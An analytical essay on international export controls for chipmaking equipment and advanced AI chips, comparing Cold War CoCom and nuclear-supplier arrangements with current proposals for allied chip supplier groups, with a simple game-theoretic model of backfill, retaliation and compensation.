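Kissinger made his promises as much out of weakness as out of tact, because Washington had little leverage over France. Today ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron all depend on American parts or technology, so Washington can back its requests with a threat.

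The threat has worked before. The Netherlands took over the control on the NXT:1980i after the United States had claimed it, and the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 covered far more trade than France gave up in 1975. But American officials negotiated privately in those cases, so the allied governments could present the result as their own decision. A public deadline makes this much harder, particularly now that Dutch ministers have promised parliament they will resist.

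ChinaTalk describes a case in which open pressure failed. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments, which had hardly been consulted, told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions a few months later. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is different because Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese for years, and because only certain companies' profits are at stake, whereas Europe saw the pipeline as vital to its energy supply. The first point is strong, but the second understates the stakes for the Dutch government, which also treats ASML as a matter of national security.

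The 1982 dispute also shows that such a threat depends on the president's willingness to carry it out. ChinaTalk expects the administration to enforce the MATCH Act no further than it has to. If the Dutch government agrees, it has less reason to change its rules within 150 days and more reason to find out first what the president would accept.

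## Proposed chip supplier groups and the incentive to leave them

An ally that tightens its export controls only because Washington threatens it may loosen them again when the threat fades. Proponents of a standing group of chip suppliers hope that members would follow the rules because they benefit from them. Some want the group to deny chips to China, while others want it to deny them to any country without proper AI regulation, or to any buyer that no government can hold to account.

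### A regime of allies

American politicians began asking for a successor to CoCom soon after its members closed it. In 1999 a House committee investigating China's acquisition of American technology called for a new agreement covering national exports of militarily useful goods. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes how interest faded in the 2000s as Washington focused on counterterrorism, then revived from about 2020. Supporters call the idea a "fifth regime", counting the two nuclear groups as one, alongside Wassenaar, the missile group, and the group for chemical and biological weapons. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, endorsed the idea in February 2023.

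Wolf and Weinstein made a detailed case for it that June in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*. Kevin Wolf ran American dual-use controls from 2010 to 2017. Their proposed regime would take up proposals that Russia blocks in the existing groups. It would also cover matters outside those groups' mandates, such as the use of commercial technology for military purposes in China or for human rights abuses anywhere. They do not list all the members, but they suggest that the United States and South Korea could lead.

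Wolf and Weinstein start with national law instead of a control list. They propose ten standards for each ally's export agency, including the power to control unlisted goods and to restrict particular countries and companies. This is a sensible place to start because some allies' laws allow few controls. Casey adds that some countries can impose certain controls only as part of an international effort. A formal group could therefore give its members legal authority that an unpublished understanding, such as the one from January 2023, might not.

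CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, written soon after the American export controls of October 2022, deals mainly with chips. It recommends a coalition that includes Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which all have sizeable chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar. Members would give one another advance notice of exports, which would let a member object before another approved even a first sale. An NSG denial notification, by contrast, reports an export that a member has already refused.

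The six-member group that Just Security calls "CoCom 2.0" would begin with chipmaking equipment. The STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would direct the secretary of state to agree on a "shared set of objectives" with allies. The bill would cover the whole supply chain, including machines, photoresists and specialty gases.

Casey also reports that some sceptics think small deals over particular chokepoints, like the one with Japan and the Netherlands, achieve most of what a new institution would. That argument has weakened since 2023, because the United States has had to reopen negotiations each time it added items to its control list. The sceptics have a stronger argument that a regime aimed at China would place a heavy burden on Europe, whose economy is far more tied to China's than it ever was to the Soviet Union's.

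### A non-proliferation regime for AI chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which borrows more from the nuclear treaty than from CoCom. It would work in stages:

1. An international AI agency sets safety and security standards for training the largest models.
2. Each country regulates its own developers to those standards, and the agency checks that it does.
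3. Members export large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that pass.
4. A country that fails can change its rules and ask again.

The proposed agreement would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to participate actively. It would cover the best AI chips, which make up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, and the very advanced equipment for making them. Importers would comply because stockpiled chips soon become outdated. Suppliers would keep to the agreement because none of them would want to sell to a "compute haven", a country whose lax rules let its developers undercut those in other countries.

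Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that other countries could resent it as they resent the NPT. Big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object. Belfield argues that the agreement would offer China a way to qualify for the best chips, which present controls refuse it. But Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, so a Chinese application would go before a panel made up entirely of China's rivals.

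*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium and keeping them from "rogue actors", chiefly terrorists. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or relocation. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might adopt similar controls out of self-interest. They point to the American programme that helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse, when a theft would have endangered both countries.

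Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global regime that can stop training runs above a computing limit, with caps on chip production as well as export controls. That regime would need China to join, since Chinese companies could otherwise make the chips outside its controls.

| Proposal | Members | Aim | Goods | Treatment of refused sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and Weinstein | Close allies | Protect common security and human rights | Whatever the allies agree to control | Officials share information and align licences as far as they can |
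| CSIS | Allies, plus Taiwan, Singapore and Israel | Slow advanced chipmaking in China | An agreed list of advanced technologies | Members give advance notice of exports |
| Just Security | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan | Limit China's production of both advanced and ordinary chips | Chipmaking tools first, then the rest of the supply chain | Members follow common licensing policies, under American pressure if necessary |
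| Belfield | Five supplier governments at the core | Make sure that countries train large models safely | The best AI chips and the tools to make them | No member sells in quantity until the buyer's country complies |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Major powers, possibly including China | Keep chips from terrorists and similar groups | Advanced AI chips | Buyers who divert chips can lose future shipments |

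The proposals do not specify a voting rule. Just Security blames the consensus rule for much of Wassenaar's trouble but does not suggest a replacement. In a group that included China, that rule would let Beijing block any addition to the list. Majority voting would prevent this, but China or any other member could ignore a decision on which it was outvoted.

### How CoCom worked

By 1949 Britain and France were worried about Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, and they took the lead in drawing up a list of goods that Western Europe would not sell to the East. According to Casey, American officials were glad to let them because they thought other Europeans would accept the idea more readily from their neighbours. By January 1950 nine governments had agreed on lists and set up a committee of experts to manage them. Membership eventually reached 17, including most of NATO, Japan and Australia.

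CoCom had no treaty, and its members applied the lists through national law, as NSG members do. It differed from the NSG in how it handled individual sales. If a French company wanted to sell one of the most sensitive items to the Soviet Union, France had to ask the committee for an exception, and any member could veto the sale. The United States' partners noticed that it asked for the most exceptions and also used its veto the most.

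Members kept CoCom's existence secret until 1953, when the American government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing enough. They never published the lists. Secrecy let European governments cooperate without defending the controls to their voters, and gave Moscow less of a pretext to retaliate. Inside the committee, each government learned what the others would sell, so it had less reason to fear that another member would quietly make the sales it had given up.

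The members never fully agreed on what CoCom was for. The United States often favoured a total embargo that would hold back the Soviet economy, and US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952. Most European governments wanted to withhold only goods with a clear military use. The Korean War led them to accept a broader embargo for a few years, but by the mid-1950s they were pressing for a shorter list, and CoCom mostly kept to military goods until it closed in March 1994. When the United States wanted to restrict more than this, it sometimes made side agreements with the relevant countries. From 1984, for example, it coordinated stricter controls on supercomputers with Japan, and later with Canada.

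An allied chip group would resemble CoCom more than the NSG in the two ways that matter most to a buyer. Its members would all be American partners, and China could not get the most advanced machines by accepting inspections. Belfield's agreement is closer to the nuclear model because any country could in principle qualify.

None of the recent proposals revives CoCom's veto, which would have let the Netherlands or Japan stop the United States from selling the H200 to China. An administration that treats chip sales as part of its trade diplomacy would be very unlikely to accept that, even in return for a veto over ASML's exports.

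CoCom also had advantages that a chip group would lack. Western Europe faced the Soviet army across a land border and sold relatively little to the East. It also depended on American aid, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end that aid for any country that let controlled goods through. Just Security describes the MATCH Act as a modern version of that threat. But the Netherlands no longer depends on American aid, and it worries far less about China than it did about the Soviet Union.

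### A small model of withholding

The following model shows when a government would gain by keeping to a chip group's rules. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a government can refuse to let one of its companies sell a machine to a buyer that the group wants to deny. Refusing costs the country a profit P. If the buyer really goes without, the country gains a security benefit B. Other suppliers may backfill a share s of the refused sale, which leaves the country with only the rest of the benefit. Refusing pays while:

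(1 − s) × B > P

With B = 12 and P = 5, this holds until s reaches 1 − 5/12, or about 0.58. Above that point the government gives up more in profit than it gains in security.

Backfill can come from other members or from China's own industry. A no-undercut rule reduces only the backfill from other members. The table starts with a case in which other members replace half of the sale and Chinese firms replace a fifth, then changes one assumption at a time.

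| Change | s | Cost of refusing | (1 − s) × 12 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 5 | 3.6 | Sell |
| A no-undercut rule restrains the other members | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 5 | 8.4 | Refuse |
| Chinese firms improve | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 5 | 4.8 | Sell |
| Other members pay compensation of 2 | 0.6 | 3 | 4.8 | Refuse |
| China retaliates, costing 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 4.8 | Sell |

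Compensation of 2 raises the limit on s from 0.58 to 0.75, so the control stays worthwhile for longer as Chinese industry catches up. If Chinese firms could replace the whole sale, the control would produce no security benefit, and the other members would have to cover the entire lost profit.

The formula leaves out the incentive to take a rival's order. Suppose two countries make the same machine, and either can fully replace the other's sale. The first number in each cell is the first country's result.

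| | Second country refuses | Second country sells |
|---|---|---|
| First country refuses | 7, 7 | −5, 5 |
| First country sells | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

If both countries refuse to sell, each gains 12 in security and loses 5 in profit. If only one refuses, it loses 5 in profit and gains no security, while the other makes an extra 5. Each country therefore does best by matching the other's choice. On these numbers, a government should refuse only if it thinks the chance that the other will also refuse is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Doubt alone can break up the group, even when both governments would prefer to keep to the rules. This is why CoCom's exchange of information was so valuable to its members, and why a shared system of denial notifications could matter as much to a chip group as its control list.

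If the profit from selling, P, is above 6, each country would do better to sell, no matter what the other did. Information alone would then not be enough to keep them from selling, and the group would also need compensation or penalties.

### Backfill in practice

The chip industry had an early case of backfill by allies in the 1990s, when China launched Project 909 to develop its own chip production. According to CSIS, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive equipment before American officials had finished discussing whether to license their own companies' sales. In the model's terms, s was close to 1, and an American refusal would have achieved very little.

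After the United States imposed export controls in October 2022, Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that Chinese customers could find alternatives to some American tools in Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere. Applied Materials lowered its sales forecast for one quarter by about $400 million. CSIS expected foreign companies to take over the American firms' markets eventually. It is hard to tell how far they would have done so, because within three months Washington had asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their companies' sales to China.

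The United States has also begun adding promises against backfill to its trade agreements. In October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia each agreed to align with American export controls and ensure that their companies did not backfill restricted sales. Neither country makes lithography machines, so they gave up little by agreeing. A similar promise would matter much more from Japan or the Netherlands, which do make them.

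Backfill by the target's own industry is slower but harder to stop. Casey cites a 2007 Pentagon study that found strict American controls on space technology had encouraged other countries, many of them allies, to build competing industries. Some analysts dispute this. A study of India's space programme concluded that a country under export controls can reach a basic capability if it invests heavily for 15 to 20 years. China is investing in its chip industry, and in late 2022 its government was reportedly preparing more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in support.

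On that evidence, s starts low for the hardest machines and rises over the years. A control can be worth its cost for a decade and then stop being worth it, so a group that never removes items from its list will eventually ask members to give up sales for no benefit. Removing an item can be awkward, because the company that lost the most business will be the first to say that the control no longer works.

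### Retaliation and compensation

China has retaliated mainly through minerals. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its first controls on immersion machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and in fibre optics. It added graphite in October and technology for making rare-earth magnets in December. In December 2024, the day after the United States issued a new round of chip rules, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

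This pressure can work even on the strongest member. In May 2025 the United States required licences for chip-design software going to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. A smaller country that depended on the same magnets would find it harder to resist alone.

Retaliation can also set members against one another. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker. South Korea did not stop Samsung and SK Hynix from taking the business. A no-undercut rule like the nuclear groups' would not have helped, because it applies when a member refuses a sale, and Micron wanted to sell. A chip group would need a separate promise that members' companies would not replace a supplier that China had shut out.

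Wolf and Weinstein accept that fear of retaliation is legitimate but argue that a coalition can reduce the harm retaliation does. Their example is Lithuania, which won support from other countries after China punished it over its ties with Taiwan. However, Lithuania sold very little to China, so its partners had only small losses to offset, while the Netherlands has far more to lose through ASML.

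Just Security proposes that every ally adopt the same controls in its own law. The United States would then no longer need to apply American law to their exports, and China could no longer use its April 2026 regulations against companies that complied with American law. That may well protect a company like ASML from contradictory legal orders. It would not stop China from retaliating by restricting minerals, since China announced the gallium licences after the Netherlands had adopted controls under Dutch law.

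Compensation could take several forms. Taiwan received better access to the American market in return for adopting American export rules. Wolf and Weinstein propose that allies meeting their standards cut unnecessary licensing on trade with one another, which would benefit every exporter. They also want members to promise not to use export controls for protectionism. Without that promise, Dutch officials could suspect that American controls on ASML were meant to help the American firm Applied Materials.

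Paying a toolmaker directly for lost orders would be difficult because the company would have an incentive to blame the group for every sale it failed to make, and in a boom it could often sell the same machine to someone else. Joint reserves of critical minerals, which G7 governments have discussed, look more practical. They would reduce the harm from Chinese retaliation for all members and would not require governments to work out what each company had lost.

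In the model, a penalty for selling has the same effect as a payment for refusing to sell, but governments do not see the two as equivalent. The Dutch objection to the MATCH Act rests partly on sovereignty, which the model does not include. A government may reject a deal that would leave it better off in the model's terms because it resents how the other side proposed it.

### Whether chip suppliers want the same thing

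In the model so far, every member puts the same value on denying the buyer. If the United States values denial at 12 and another government values it at 6, the second government stops refusing to sell once s passes about 0.17. If it valued denial at 4, it would sell even if nobody else could replace the machine.

The nuclear suppliers had more similar values than chip suppliers do, since even rivals feared new nuclear states. Chip suppliers disagree about what they are trying to prevent. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A Just Security article also argues for stopping China from dominating the simple chips used in cars. Belfield is concerned about unsafe training of AI models, wherever it happens, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about terrorists.

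These aims require different control lists. Keeping the largest possible lead means withholding advanced chips and the tools to make them. It would also rule out selling China the H200, which Washington now allows case by case. Stopping China from making simple chips means restricting old machines that have no connection with AI. Keeping chips from terrorists requires no controls on lithography.

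Members of a chip group could arguably agree on which goods to control without agreeing on why. CoCom's members kept a common list of military goods even though they argued for decades over whether the controls were meant to weaken the Soviet economy or just the Soviet army. A chip group could probably agree to control EUV machines, which none of the suppliers currently sells to China. Agreeing on older immersion machines and repairs would be much harder, because how strict a government wants to be about these depends on its reasons for controlling them.

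The nuclear suppliers were also less united than the objection implies, since France and China sold to Pakistan and Russia sold to India. All three governments feared new nuclear states, which gave them a reason to belong to the group but did not prevent those sales. Chip suppliers could also tolerate some cheating, but they would need a comparable reason to stay in a group.

A crisis could bring the chip suppliers together. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led the United States and 37 other countries to commit to similar export controls on Russia and Belarus. Wolf and Weinstein warned that this unity would fade unless governments wrote it into their laws and budgets. The broad agreement that followed the outbreak of the Korean War lasted only a few years. An attack on Taiwan would presumably unite the chip suppliers, but by then the controls would have failed in one of their main purposes.

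### A narrower aim that China might share

A group could instead try to keep the largest clusters of AI chips away from buyers that answer to no government. Before selling that many chips, members would check who owned the data centre, who would use it and whether the host country regulated it. Few legitimate customers would fail these checks, so members would lose little by refusing those who did. If P were 1 and B were 4, refusing would be worthwhile until s reached 0.75, a higher limit than in the main example despite the smaller benefit. China might also gain from such a rule, and its membership would lower s because Huawei is an obvious alternative supplier.

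A rule about large clusters would probably apply mostly to rich companies and to states with lax laws. Belfield expects training the largest models to cost billions of dollars, which is more than any start-up or terrorist cell could afford. Terrorists would more plausibly steal a trained model or download one that somebody had released. *Superintelligence Strategy* deals with that danger separately, through better security for model weights.

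Members would then have to decide who counts as accountable. A Chinese cloud company is accountable to the Chinese government, which is what worries the US government. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope for Chinese cooperation, give the example of a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China when they describe smuggling.

Cold War export controls suggest that a government can restrict sales to a rival while cooperating with it on other controls. From 1975, the United States negotiated terms for nuclear exports with Soviet officials in London while it restricted Soviet purchases of advanced technology through CoCom. Similarly, a narrow group could withhold EUV machines from China while a broader group included China.

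The Soviet Union, however, already had its own reactors, enrichment plants and bombs, so the nuclear rules denied it nothing it needed. China would have to help keep AI chips from others while American rules kept it from buying the best ones. It would probably want some of those chips in return, which Belfield's agreement would allow if China met the standards. Such sales looked unlikely when Belfield proposed the agreement in 2024, but the United States has since agreed to sell China the H200 without asking it to help keep chips from others.
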